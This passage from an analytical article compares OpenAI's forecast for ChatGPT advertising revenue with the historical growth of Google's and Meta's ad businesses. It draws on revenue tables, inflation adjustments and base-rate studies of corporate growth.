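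Chatbots have not yet made Google's search business shrink. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years and credited the company's investments in AI. The figures can't show how much faster search would have grown without ChatGPT.

### How much of the growth was Google's own doing

Google grew while advertisers were moving their budgets from print and television to the internet. Battelle points out that companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital channels in 2001, compared with more than 70% today. He calls this a once-in-a-lifetime shift, and argues that Google and Facebook were creating new markets while OpenAI has to take business from them. That contrast is probably too simple, because Google also took plenty of business from incumbents such as newspapers and telephone directories. But those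 incumbents couldn't copy a search engine, whereas Google can respond to OpenAI by putting ads in its own chatbot.

The revenue figures are also not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices have risen by roughly three-quarters since 2004, so Google's $3.1 billion that year is worth about $5.5 billion in today's money. Adjusting for inflation makes Google's early growth look more impressive next to OpenAI's projections than it does in the table.

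Google's managers did not publicly forecast its advertising revenue. In the prospectus, the founders told investors they did not plan to give earnings forecasts and couldn't predict the business within a narrow range even for a single quarter. The company did warn that its growth rate had already declined and would keep declining as revenue rose, and growth did slow, apart from a few rebounds.

One company's accounts can't show how much of its advertising revenue came from a good product and how much from good timing. Comparing Google's accounts with Meta's helps somewhat, because Meta began selling ads later and on a very different product, but it benefited from the same shift in advertising budgets.

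## Meta's advertising revenue in its accounts, 2009 to 2026

Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, sold its first ads about four years after Google did. By 2025 its ad revenue was two-thirds of Google's. The table's figures for 2007 to 2011 come from Facebook's *Amendment No. 4 to Form S-1* (2012), a version of the prospectus for its stock market listing. Later figures come from its annual reports and results announcements, including Facebook's *10-K* for 2014, *10-K* for 2016 and *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2020), Meta's *Annual Report 2023*, and Meta (2026).

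| Year | Ad revenue ($ billion) | Growth multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.15 (total revenue) | – |
| 2008 | 0.27 (total revenue) | 1.8 |
| 2009 | 0.76 | 2.9 (total revenue) |
| 2010 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 2011 | 3.2 | 1.69 |
| 2012 | 4.3 | 1.36 |
| 2013 | 7.0 | 1.63 |
| 2014 | 11.5 | 1.65 |
| 2015 | 17.1 | 1.49 |
| 2016 | 26.9 | 1.57 |
| 2017 | 39.9 | 1.49 |
| 2018 | 55.0 | 1.38 |
| 2019 | 69.7 | 1.27 |
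| 2020 | 84.2 | 1.21 |
| 2021 | 114.9 | 1.37 |
| 2022 | 113.6 | 0.99 |
| 2023 | 131.9 | 1.16 |
| 2024 | 160.6 | 1.22 |
| 2025 | 196.2 | 1.22 |

Meta did not publish its ad revenue for 2007 and 2008 separately. Advertising made up 98% of total revenue in 2009, so total revenue in those two earlier years was probably only slightly higher than ad revenue.

Meta's ad revenue was larger than Google's when its growth slowed. Google's ad revenue was growing 17% a year in 2013 and 2014, when it was between $50 billion and $60 billion. Meta's ad revenue reached that range in 2018 and was still growing 38% a year. OpenAI expects to more than double its ad revenue in the year it reaches $53 billion.

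Meta, like OpenAI, sells most of its ads in its own apps, and it does not make the large payments to partners that Google does. Its ad revenue is therefore easier than Google's to compare directly with OpenAI's forecast.

### When Meta began selling ads

Sources differ on when Meta's ad business began. Facebook opened as a website for college students in February 2004 and was selling small ads within months. In November 2007 it launched Facebook Ads, a self-service system that let businesses create an ad and choose who would see it. It did not make ads a regular part of the News Feed, the scrolling list of friends' posts, until 2012. Battelle dates the business from 2006, when the News Feed appeared, and puts first-year ad revenue at $80 million in today's money, or about $50 million at the time.

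The best starting date for comparing Meta with OpenAI is November 2007, when Meta launched Facebook Ads, its counterpart to Google's AdWords and to the self-service system that OpenAI opened in its first months of selling ads. Starting in 2012 would be far too late, because Meta had already sold $3.2 billion of ads in 2011. Counting from 2004 would add more than three years in which Meta hardly tried to sell ads, making OpenAI's start look faster.

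Meta started selling ads in late 2007, so its second full year of selling them was 2009, in the middle of a recession. Its total revenue nearly tripled that year, while Google's ad revenue grew 8%. A young ad business can evidently grow through a recession, but Meta's audience more than doubled in 2009, and ChatGPT's is no longer growing that fast.

### The number of ads and the price of each

Meta reports how much the number of ads it shows and the average price per ad change each year. These are the changes for some of the years in the revenue table:

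| Year | Ads shown | Price per ad | Ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +42% | +18% | +69% |
| 2013 | +20% | +36% | +63% |
| 2014 | −40% | +173% | +65% |
| 2015 | −38% | +140% | +49% |
| 2016 | +50% | +5% | +57% |
| 2022 | +18% | −16% | −1% |
| 2023 | +28% | −9% | +16% |
| 2025 | +12% | +9% | +22% |

Meta showed 40% fewer ads in 2014 than in 2013, but the average price per ad rose 173%. If it had shown 100 ads at $1 each in 2013, it would have shown 60 at $2.73 each in 2014, and its revenue would have risen 64%, from $100 to $163.80. Its advertising revenue actually rose 65%, and the difference comes from rounding.

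The price rose so much partly because the ads changed. In the third quarter of 2014, Meta replaced some of the small ads outside the News Feed with fewer, more prominent ones. People were also moving from computers to phones, where they saw fewer ads but a larger share of them appeared in the News Feed, where people paid attention to them. From 2013 to 2015, the number of ads fell by 63% and the average price rose to about six and a half times its earlier level, with much of the increase due to better ad space.

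A higher price per ad does not always bring in more money, either. Late in 2011 Meta raised the minimum price in its ad auction to keep out low-quality ads. The average price rose and Meta showed fewer ads, but the company estimated that the two effects on revenue roughly canceled out.

This history gives OpenAI some reason for optimism, because Meta more than doubled its ad revenue in two years while showing fewer ads. But Meta did this by putting ads between friends' posts, where people could hardly miss them. People can stop reading a ChatGPT answer before they reach the ads below it.

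### Small advertisers and a growing audience

Facebook Ads let a business choose its audience by age, location, gender and interests. A climbing gym could pay to reach only adults under 40 who lived nearby and had listed climbing as a hobby. Meta told investors in 2012 that audiences ranged from millions of people for global brands to a few hundred for local businesses. An ad shown to a few hundred people would not bring in enough money to cover a salesperson's time, so ads for such small audiences could be profitable only if businesses bought them through a self-service system.

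Meta's accounts list a growing number of advertisers among the reasons for revenue growth in every year from 2013 to 2016, but they don't show how much revenue came from small businesses. The company also became less dependent on its largest customer. Zynga, which made games played on Facebook, supplied 12% of Meta's total revenue in 2011 through the ads it bought and the fees it paid on sales of virtual goods. No customer supplied as much as 10% in any year from 2012 to 2016.

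In the early years, Meta's ad revenue grew mainly because more people used Facebook. It rose 145% in 2010, when monthly users rose 69% and Meta put more ads on each page. In 2011 monthly users rose another 39%.

Facebook had 901 million monthly users in March 2012, eight years after it opened, and Meta sold $4.3 billion of ads that year. ChatGPT already had more than 900 million weekly users in the month its first ads appeared. OpenAI can therefore increase its ad revenue quickly at first by showing ads to existing users, but it has less room than Meta had to grow by adding users.

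Meta later began targeting ads by what people did as well as what they said about themselves. It gave online shops and app makers software that reported to Meta when a visitor looked at a product or bought it. If someone put a tent in a shopping basket and left without paying, the shop could show that person an ad for the tent on Facebook. Meta could also look for other people who behaved like the shop's customers. This made its ads more valuable, but it required information from other companies' websites and apps.

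### The move to phones

In March 2012, 488 million people used Facebook on mobile devices, where Meta had not shown ads before. Meta began putting ads in the mobile News Feed that month, but warned investors that it could not be certain of earning meaningful revenue from them. Its ad revenue grew 36% that year, the slowest growth until 2019.

Meta's caution turned out to be unnecessary. Mobile ads made up 11% of ad revenue in 2012, 45% in 2013, 65% in 2014, 77% in 2015 and 83% in 2016. Mobile ad revenue rose from about $0.5 billion to $22.3 billion, which was 97% of the growth in ad revenue over those four years. Revenue from ads on computers rose only from $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion.

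Phones did not add the full $22 billion, because some of the mobile revenue replaced revenue that Meta would otherwise have earned on computers. But without phones, Meta would probably have had a much smaller business. Meta was also lucky that people were buying smartphones and spending more time online just as it learned to sell mobile ads. OpenAI cannot count on another new device to increase ChatGPT's ad revenue in the same way, although it is developing its own hardware.

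### Instagram and AI

By 2016 Meta was running out of room for more ads in the News Feed, and it told investors that showing more ads would contribute less to growth. Marketing Dive reported that in the last quarter of 2017 the number of ads grew only 4%, while the price per ad rose 43%. These results came mainly from ads in the Facebook and Instagram feeds.

Meta agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with no revenue, in April 2012. Businesses that already advertised on Facebook could later extend a campaign to Instagram using the same tools, so Meta didn't have to recruit a new set of advertisers. Meta's accounts don't report Instagram's revenue separately. According to documents from the US government's antitrust case, Instagram's ad revenue was about $32 billion in 2021, or 28% of Meta's total.

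In recent years, Meta has attributed much of its growth to AI. It uses AI to choose the posts and videos people see, which can keep them in the apps longer and make room for more ads. It also uses AI to predict which ad each person is most likely to respond to, which makes each ad space more valuable, as Google's click predictions did.

PPC Land (2026) attributed the 24% growth in ad revenue in late 2025 to AI improvements in ad selection, ad creation tools and campaign automation. Meta had doubled the size of the computing cluster that trained GEM, its ad-ranking model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Instagram's short videos, called Reels, had reached an annual run rate of more than $50 billion, according to Marketing Dive.

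The growth in 2025 fits this explanation, because Meta showed more ads and charged more for each. But strong demand from advertisers would also raise prices, and the accounts don't provide a way to distinguish the two causes.

### The fall in 2022

Meta's ad revenue fell for the first time in 2022, by 1%. The number of ads rose 18%, but the average price per ad fell 16% (1.18 × 0.84 = 0.99).

Apple was partly responsible. In April 2021 it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. Suppose someone saw an ad for running shoes on Instagram and bought the shoes on the shop's website the next day. Tracking let Meta connect the sale to the ad, show the shop that the ad had worked and look for similar buyers. Without it, the shop could credit fewer sales to the ad, so it had less reason to bid as much for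 the next one.

*Meta's brutal earnings report helps explain its metaverse shift* (Carpenter, 2022) reports that Zuckerberg had worried for years about the power of the companies that control phone operating systems. During Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results Conference Call* (2022), chief financial officer Dave Wehner estimated that Apple's changes would cost the company around $10 billion in 2022. Adding $10 billion to that year's ad revenue would turn the 1% fall into growth of about 8%. But Wehner's figure was a forecast, and Meta was in a public dispute with Apple and had an interest in blaming it.

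Meta was also losing users' time to the video app TikTok that year. It responded by promoting Reels, which earned less than the main feed at the time. According to AdExchanger, Zuckerberg admitted that Reels took some time away from the feed and that "we actually lose money" as a result. Advertisers were cautious about the economy, too. Search Engine Land's *Meta blames weak advertising demand, rivals for Q4 2022 revenue decline* (2023) reports that European ad revenue fell 16% in the fourth quarter, while North American revenue was flat.

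The strong dollar caused some of the European fall. Meta's worldwide ad revenue fell 4% in the fourth quarter, but at constant exchange rates it would have risen 2%, according to Madison and Wall's *Meta Read-Throughs For Advertising*.

Google faced the same strong dollar and cautious advertisers, but its ad revenue grew 7% in 2022. It depends less on tracking because it can choose a search ad from the words a person types. The gap of about eight percentage points between the two companies' growth rates is a rough measure of the problems specific to Meta, including Apple's rules and TikTok, though it can't separate their effects.

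Like Google, OpenAI can choose ads based on what a person types. It is more exposed when advertisers want to pay only for purchases, since those usually happen on the advertiser's own website. Apple's rules also apply to ChatGPT's iPhone app, and OpenAI has no phone operating system of its own.

Meta's ad revenue recovered in 2023 because the company showed 28% more ads, which more than made up for a further fall of 9% in the average price per ad.

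### Results in 2026

Growth has been faster in 2026. Meta's total revenue, nearly all of it from ads, rose 33% in the first quarter, according to Meta (2026), and 28% in the second. Ad revenue in the third quarter was $63.1 billion, up 26% from $50.1 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The number of people who used Meta's apps each day rose only 3%. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that the number of ads rose 10% and their average price rose 14%. In the United States and Canada, the price rose 23%, according to Rijo's *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (2026).

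Revenue figures do not include legal costs. Meta's expenses for the quarter included $9.9 billion for a settlement with US states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. Rijo also reported that a New Mexico judge had ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading people about privacy, a ruling that Meta will appeal.

Meta expects total revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion in the fourth quarter, which usually brings in the most revenue because of holiday shopping. From 2012 to 2016, its ad revenue rose by 22% to 31% between the third and fourth quarters, then fell by 3% to 8% in the first quarter of the following year. If ChatGPT's ads follow the same pattern, OpenAI will struggle to maintain its post-Cyber Monday run rate of $3 billion into early 2027 unless it also adds users or advertisers quickly.

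If Meta's fourth-quarter forecast is right and advertising's share of revenue stays about the same, the company will sell around $250 billion of ads in 2026, up about $54 billion from $196 billion in 2025. OpenAI expects its ad revenue to grow by $47 billion in 2030, from $53 billion the year before. An increase of that size is therefore possible for an ad business, but Meta's starting revenue was about 3.7 times as large as OpenAI's would be.

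## How many years Google and Meta took to reach the projected sizes

Google took 14 years to grow from the ad revenue OpenAI projects for 2026 to the revenue OpenAI projects for 2030, and Meta took ten. OpenAI has told investors to expect the same growth in four years.

Those counts are based on the crossing year, which is the first full year in which a company's ad revenue is at or above a given size.

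| Ad revenue | Google | Meta | OpenAI's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 2004 ($3.1 billion) | 2011 ($3.2 billion) | 2026 |
| $11 billion | 2007 ($16.4 billion) | 2014 ($11.5 billion) | 2027 |
| $25 billion | 2010 ($28.2 billion) | 2016 ($26.9 billion) | 2028 |
| $53 billion | 2014 ($59.1 billion) | 2018 ($55.0 billion) | 2029 |
| $100 billion | 2018 ($116.3 billion) | 2021 ($114.9 billion) | 2030 |
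| Years from first to last | 14 | 10 | 4 |

OpenAI expects to grow from one of these sizes to the next in a single year, four times in a row, but neither Google nor Meta ever did so. Meta came closest, taking two years to go from $11 billion to $25 billion and two more to reach $53 billion. Google's 2014 figure comes from that year's annual report. A later report gave $59.6 billion, which doesn't change the year Google crossed the threshold.

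Counting in whole years is imprecise. According to Google's *Form 10-K* (2009), the company sold $10.49 billion of advertising in 2006, less than 5% short of $11 billion, but the table lists it as reaching that size in 2007. If revenue grew at a steady rate between one annual figure and the next, Google took an estimated 13.5 years to grow from exactly $2.5 billion to exactly $100 billion in yearly advertising revenue, and Meta took 10.0, so rounding to whole years makes little difference.

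Deducting Google's payments to partners doesn't change the count either, because it delays the first and last crossings by a year each.

### Counting from the first ads

Counting from $2.5 billion leaves out the years each company took to get there. This table instead gives the number of years, rounded to the nearest whole year, from the opening of each company's main ad business to the end of each crossing year. Google's AdWords opened in October 2000, Facebook Ads in November 2007 and ads in ChatGPT in February 2026.

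| Ad revenue | Google | Meta | OpenAI's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 4 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| $11 billion | 7 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| $25 billion | 10 years | 9 years | 3 years |
| $53 billion | 14 years | 11 years | 4 years |
| $100 billion | 18 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Google and Meta started seven years apart with very different products, and each took about four years to reach $2.5 billion in advertising revenue. OpenAI planned to get there in less than one year, about three years faster. To meet the whole forecast, it has to be 13 years faster than Google and nine years faster than Meta. It has to gain ten of the 13 years on Google, and six of the nine on Meta, after reaching $2.5 billion.

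The launch dates are debatable. Google's *10-K for the fiscal year ended December 31, 2005* dates its first ads to early 2000, when its sales staff began selling text ads priced by the number of times people saw them. Counting from then adds less than a year to Google's time.

cafetechinenglish counts 15 years for Google and 14 for Meta, without giving start dates. The figure for Meta fits a start in 2007. The figure for Google would need a start in 2003, when it was already selling $1.4 billion of ads a year, so 18 is the better number.

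### Adjusting for inflation

A dollar bought more in 2004 than it does now, so Google had to build a bigger business in real terms to sell $2.5 billion of advertising. Correcting for this takes one multiplication. US Inflation Calculator's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U) from 1913 to 2026* lists the average level of US consumer prices for each year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) puts the level for October 2026 at 337.5. In 2003 the average was 184.0. Google's ad revenue that year, in today's money, was therefore:

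$1.42 billion × (337.5 ÷ 184.0) = $2.6 billion.

That is enough to move its first crossing from 2004 to 2003. The same calculation for every year gives these results:

| Ad revenue in October 2026 dollars | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 2003 | 2010 |
| $11 billion | 2006 | 2014 |
| $25 billion | 2007 | 2016 |
| $53 billion | 2011 | 2017 |
| $100 billion | 2016 | 2020 |
| Years from first to last | 13 | 10 |

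The adjustment shortens Google's time by one year and leaves Meta's unchanged. The effect is small because the adjustment brings forward both the start and the finish. Raising Google's 2003 revenue by 83% moves the start only one year earlier, because its revenue was more than doubling every year at that point. By the late 2010s the correction is smaller, at around 35% to 40%, but it moves the finish two years earlier because Google was growing more slowly.

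OpenAI's forecast needs adjusting too, because the $100 billion is in 2030 dollars. If prices rise 3% a year, a little less than the 3.7% rise in the year to September 2026, $100 billion in 2030 will buy what $89 billion buys now. Google took 12 years to pass that level, in 2015, and Meta took nine, in 2019. This is the fairest version of the comparison and the most favorable to OpenAI, but both companies still took two to three times as long as the forecast allows.

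### Growth from the same size

Another test is how fast Google and Meta grew in the year after they were about as large as OpenAI expects to be. For each projected size, the table uses the year when the company's revenue was closest to it in percentage terms.

| Starting from about | OpenAI's forecast | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 4.4 | 1.93 (2004 to 2005) | 1.36 (2011 to 2012) |
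| $11 billion | 2.3 | 1.56 (2006 to 2007) | 1.49 (2014 to 2015) |
| $25 billion | 2.1 | 1.23 (2009 to 2010) | 1.49 (2016 to 2017) |
| $53 billion | 1.9 | 1.17 (2013 to 2014) | 1.27 (2018 to 2019) |

Google last doubled its ad revenue in 2004, starting from $1.4 billion. Meta last did so in 2010, starting from less than $0.8 billion. OpenAI expects its ad revenue to grow from $2.5 billion to $11 billion, then to $25 billion and then to $53 billion, more than doubling each time, before almost doubling again.

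If OpenAI earned its projected $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and then matched Google's growth in the four years after 2004, its ad revenue in 2030 would be $16.8 billion. With Meta's growth in the four years after 2011, it would be $13.5 billion. Both figures are below OpenAI's projection for 2028.

A defender of the forecast can reply that young businesses grow fast because they are young, so OpenAI should be compared with Google and Meta at the same age. On that basis, the forecast looks much less strange. Google's ad revenue rose about 90-fold between 2001, the first full year of AdWords, and 2005. Its annual growth multiples were 6.1, 3.5, 2.2 and 1.93, each higher than OpenAI's projected multiple for the same stage. Meta's ad revenue rose only 16-fold between 2008 and 2012, compared with the 40-fold rise projected for OpenAI.

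Age is a poor basis for comparing Google with OpenAI because Google started from $67 million, while OpenAI's projected starting point is 37 times as large. A business as small as Google was then can multiply its sales by signing up a few thousand more shops. Google attributed its slowing growth partly to "the difficulty of maintaining growth rates as our revenues increase", and gave much the same explanation in its annual reports for 2008 and 2014. Age doesn't predict Meta's growth well either. Its ad revenue grew 36% in the fifth full year after it launched Facebook Ads and 57% in the ninth.

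### Dollars added each year

A small company can grow by a large percentage while adding little revenue, so this table compares growth in dollars. For each yearly increase in OpenAI's forecast, it gives the first year Google added at least that much ad revenue, the first year Meta did, and the amount each added.

| Added in one year | OpenAI's forecast | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion | 2027 | 2014 ($8.5 billion) | 2016 ($9.8 billion) |
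| $14 billion | 2028 | 2017 ($16.0 billion) | 2018 ($15.1 billion) |
| $28 billion | 2029 | 2021 ($62.6 billion) | 2021 ($30.8 billion) |
| $47 billion | 2030 | 2021 ($62.6 billion) | 2026 (about $54 billion, expected) |

Google's ad revenue rose by $8.509 billion in 2014, slightly more than the increase OpenAI projects for its second year of selling ads. By then, Google had been selling ads for 14 years and already had more than $50 billion in annual ad revenue.

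Inflation matters more here than it did for the years when the companies reached the projected sizes. Google added $5.9 billion in 2007, or $9.6 billion in today's money, so its inflation-adjusted annual increase reached $8.5 billion seven years earlier than the table shows. But Google's 2006 revenue was already about $17.6 billion in today's money, seven times what OpenAI projected for 2026.

Google's record increase of $62.6 billion in advertising revenue in 2021 is the best evidence that a single company can add $47 billion in one year. But 2021 was unusual because it followed the pandemic dip, and Google added an average of $37 billion a year over 2020 and 2021. Google's revenue grew 43% in 2021, from a base of $146.9 billion, while OpenAI's would need to grow 89% to add $47 billion.

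OpenAI expects to add $97.5 billion in annual ad revenue between 2026 and 2030. Google first added that much in four years between 2017 and 2021, starting from $95.4 billion. Meta should do so for the first time between 2022 and 2026, starting from $113.6 billion. Both companies therefore started with about as much ad revenue as OpenAI hopes to reach in 2030. A large ad business can earn a lot more from its existing customers by making their ads work a little better, while OpenAI would first have to find most of its customers.

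### Battelle's projection from Google's early years

Battelle compared the three companies by age in September 2026. He put first-year ad revenue, in today's money, at $169 million for Google and $80 million for Facebook, and estimated that OpenAI would sell $500 million in its first full year. He called OpenAI's start unequaled. But he calculated that even if OpenAI matched Google's growth over its first five years, it would fall $67 billion short of $100 billion, which implies revenue of about $33 billion in year five.

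Battelle's start date for Google is sound, because 2001 was the first full year of AdWords, but his revenue figure is less so. According to Google's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, total revenue in 2001 was $86.4 million, or about $165 million in today's money, with 77% from advertising. Battelle most likely used total revenue, which included fees from websites that licensed Google's search engine. Ad revenue alone was about $127 million in today's money, so his estimate for OpenAI is nearly four times Google's 2001 ad revenue, rather than three.

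The same mix-up makes Google's growth look slower than it was. From 2001 to 2005, its total revenue rose 71-fold and its ad revenue about 90-fold. Starting from $500 million, OpenAI would reach $36 billion if it matched Google's total revenue growth and $45 billion if it matched the ad revenue growth. Battelle's $33 billion is lower than either, probably because he also adjusted Google's growth for inflation. Adjusting the total revenue growth this way gives $32 billion, close to his figure. But OpenAI's $100 billion target includes future inflation, so it is more consistent to leave inflation in Google's growth too.

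The start date has a much larger effect. This table applies the growth in Google's total revenue over four years to Battelle's $500 million, without adjusting for inflation. It uses total revenue so that it can include 2000, the year Google sold its first ads.

| Google's first year | Growth over the next four years | OpenAI's fifth year | Short of $100 billion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 167-fold | $83 billion | $17 billion |
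| 2001 | 71-fold | $36 billion | $64 billion |
| 2002 | 24-fold | $12 billion | $88 billion |

Moving the start by one year can make most of the forecast look either plausible or implausible. The year 2000 is hard to defend as a start because AdWords was open for less than three months of it and Google's total revenue was $19 million. The year 2002 is a stronger choice because Google began charging by the click then, and ChatGPT's advertisers could already pay that way in the first year.

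Battelle's start date for Facebook, 2006, is weaker because it comes before the launch of Facebook Ads. If 2008 is counted as Facebook's first full year of advertising, its first-year revenue was about $430 million in today's money, not $80 million. OpenAI's estimated first-year revenue is then only slightly higher than Facebook's, rather than six times as high. Starting from $500 million, OpenAI would reach about $19 billion in year five if it grew as Facebook did from 2006, but about $8 billion if it grew as Facebook did from 2008.

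Battelle's estimate of $500 million now looks too low. He made it just after OpenAI announced a run rate of $1 billion, and EconoTimes has since reported Friar's figure of $2 billion for the weeks before the holidays. If sales grew steadily between the run rates OpenAI has disclosed, its ad revenue for 2026 will be a little over $700 million. Multiplying that by 71 gives about $50 billion for 2030, which narrows Battelle's gap but is still only half of what OpenAI told investors. This calculation assumes that OpenAI's ad business can grow as fast as Google's did from 2001, even though it is starting out ten times as large.

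In 2025 Battelle tried a different starting point, the year before each company's stock market listing. Total revenue that year was $1.5 billion at Google and $3.7 billion at Facebook, much closer to the $2.5 billion OpenAI projected from ads in 2026. Over the next five years, Google's total revenue grew by more than 70% a year and Facebook's by nearly 50%. If OpenAI met its 2026 projection and then grew at those rates, its ad revenue in 2030 would be roughly $21 billion or $12 billion. These results are close to those from the comparison by size, and they are more believable than any that start from Google's first $67 million or $86 million.

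### What OpenAI's head start explains

There are good reasons to expect OpenAI to reach these sizes faster than Google and Meta did. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users before it showed any ads. Google and Meta also had to teach businesses to buy ads online, whereas OpenAI's customers have bought them for years and already have staff who can run the campaigns and software that connects an ad to a sale. cafetechinenglish makes this argument too, and adds that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did.

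OpenAI's first months fit the argument well. More than 600 advertisers bought ads in the first six weeks, and by the end of August OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers. According to Axios, OpenAI opened a test version of its self-service system to US businesses in early May, less than three months after its first ad. Meta took more than three years to get from its first ads to Facebook Ads. *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI sold to advertisers in one country in April and in 63 by September 24.

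The measurement tools are the weakest part of the case. Advertisers have these tools, but the tools have to work with ChatGPT, and cafetechinenglish wrote in the spring that OpenAI still needed better ways to show advertisers whether their campaigns were succeeding.

Most of these advantages work only once. OpenAI can open each country to advertisers only one time, and it opened dozens in its first year. Google spread its expansion abroad over many years. It opened its first office outside the United States in 2001, and the foreign share of its revenue rose from 29% in 2003 to 51% in 2008. Customers outside the United States supplied just over half of its growth in those five years. OpenAI will still get some growth from its expansion in 2027, because many countries will have ads for a full year for the first time. But few large markets will be left to open by 2029, when revenue is forecast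 to more than double from $25 billion to $53 billion.

ChatGPT's audience gives OpenAI a real advantage over Google and Meta in their first years, but a much smaller one over Meta when it passed $2.5 billion in annual ad revenue, the first size in OpenAI's forecast. ClickZ's *Facebook IPO Reveals $3.1B in Ad Sales Last Year* (2012) reported from the company's filing that Facebook had 845 million users, 483 million of them active every day. Meta's audience was by then nearly as large as ChatGPT's was when OpenAI launched ads, and Meta also had a working self-service system and four years of experience. Meta then took ten years to reach $100 billion. ChatGPT's audience has grown since February to more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but that growth is hardly enough to cut the time from ten years to the four in OpenAI's forecast.

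A fast start alone would not explain most of OpenAI's forecast. If OpenAI sold $11 billion of advertising in 2027, as projected, and then grew at the pace Google did after passing that size, it would reach $100 billion in 2038. At Meta's pace, it would get there in 2034.

The strongest historical support for a faster pace is that Meta grew from $2.5 billion to $100 billion in ten years, while Google took 14. Both had taken equally long to reach $2.5 billion, but by the time Meta grew from there to $100 billion, Google had spent years getting advertisers used to buying online. If OpenAI improved on Meta by the same proportion, it would need about seven years, going from $2.5 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2033. However, two companies are far too few to establish a trend, and Meta's fastest growth at large sizes came while its users were moving to phones.

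## How often any company has grown this fast

Google and Meta are only two companies, and both were exceptionally successful. A larger sample gives a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. If one in ten companies of a certain size doubled its sales within three years, 10% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that another company of that size will do the same. Anything special about that company can then raise or lower the estimate.

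### Growth records since 1950

In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Morgan Stanley researchers Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) compared OpenAI's forecast of its total revenue with the growth of past companies. The forecast, from autumn 2025, has revenue rising from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. They compared this with the five-year growth of US public companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars, using 18,897 growth records from 1950 to 2024.

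Sales in these records grew an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10.6 percentage points. If growth rates followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the records would lie within one standard deviation of the average, between −3.6% and 17.6%. OpenAI's 108% is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, and no company in the sample had grown that fast.

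Mauboussin and Callahan ran the same test on two other forecasts:

| Forecast | Start | End | Growth per year | Past records from a similar size | Records that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total revenue from 2024 | $3.7 billion | $145 billion (2029) | 108% | 18,897 | 0 |
| OpenAI's total revenue from 2025 | $13 billion | $200 billion (2030) | 73% | almost 3,700 | 0 |
| Oracle's cloud business from fiscal 2025 | $10 billion | $166 billion (fiscal 2030) | 75% | 4,385 | 0 |

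OpenAI has since raised its 2030 forecast to $284 billion, or growth of 85% a year from 2025, which no company of that size has achieved either. *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) reports that the internet provider AOL came closest to the 108%, growing 103% a year from 1997 to 2001. AOL reached that rate by merging with Time Warner, a media company with more than five times AOL's sales.

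These tests don't cover OpenAI's advertising forecast, but its starting point of $2.5 billion falls within the first sample's range. The forecast needs growth of 151% a year for four years, and very high growth is easier to sustain for four years than for five. For a five-year comparison, suppose OpenAI reaches $100 billion of ad revenue in 2030 and then doesn't grow in 2031. Its ad revenue would have grown fortyfold in five years, or 109% a year, which is still faster than AOL's growth.

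### From a base rate to an updated belief

Mauboussin and Callahan recommend starting with the base rate and adjusting it as results come in. This is the idea behind Bayes' theorem, a formula for combining an initial belief with new evidence.

The base rate is zero, and under the formula no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. One common fix is to divide 3 by the number of records, which gives 3 ÷ 18,897, or about 1 in 6,300. This is too precise, because the records come from only 2,229 companies and many overlap. For example, a company's growth from 1990 to 1995 and from 1991 to 1996 can count as two records. Dividing 3 by the number of companies instead gives about 1 in 740. Either way, the starting probability is far below 1%.

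Good early results can greatly raise such a low probability. Imagine 6,300 companies, one of which will go on to match the forecast. That company is almost certain to at least triple its sales in the first year. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the others, or about six companies, also do so. A company that triples its sales is then one of about seven, so its chance of matching the forecast has risen from 1 in 6,300 to roughly 1 in 7. If 1 in 100 of the others tripled their sales, the chance would rise only to about 1 in 64. Both rates are invented, but they show that the chance depends on how often companies start this fast and then fall short of the forecast.

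OpenAI more than tripled its total revenue in 2025, from $3.7 billion to about $13 billion. Mauboussin and Callahan count this in its favor, along with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok. They still consider the probability low, though they don't give an updated figure. They also note that gaining users doesn't necessarily lead to sales.

### Inflation, comparison groups and new technology

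Mauboussin and Callahan's result holds after adjusting for inflation, which readers had asked about after the first paper. With records up to 2025 included, average growth is 6.9% a year before the adjustment and 3.7% after it, and the spread hardly changes. OpenAI's forecast also includes future inflation, so removing inflation from both the forecast and the historical records leaves the gap between them about as wide.

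Other readers wanted to compare OpenAI only with technology companies. Mauboussin and Callahan replied that the full sample already contains every technology company, so narrowing it cannot add a faster-growing company. They suspect the request comes from the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a specific story is more likely than a general one that includes it.

Their reply establishes what the record is, but a base rate is a frequency, and fast growth could be more frequent in a smaller group. If five of 19,000 records showed extreme growth, and all five were among 350 records of software companies, the frequency would be 1 in 3,800 in the full sample and 1 in 70 in software. The real difference appears to be much smaller. Software companies grew by an average of 5.4% a year, more slowly than the full sample, but their standard deviation was 14.7 points, compared with 11.1 for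 the full sample. Extreme growth is therefore probably more common in software, but 108% a year is still about seven standard deviations above the software average.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI is a new kind of technology, so old records may not apply. Mauboussin and Callahan partly accept this. They write that "nothing in past results" shows that OpenAI's projected growth is unachievable, though it would be unprecedented. They add that companies whose main assets are software and ideas tend to grow faster than those that rely on factories, and that such companies now make up more of the economy.

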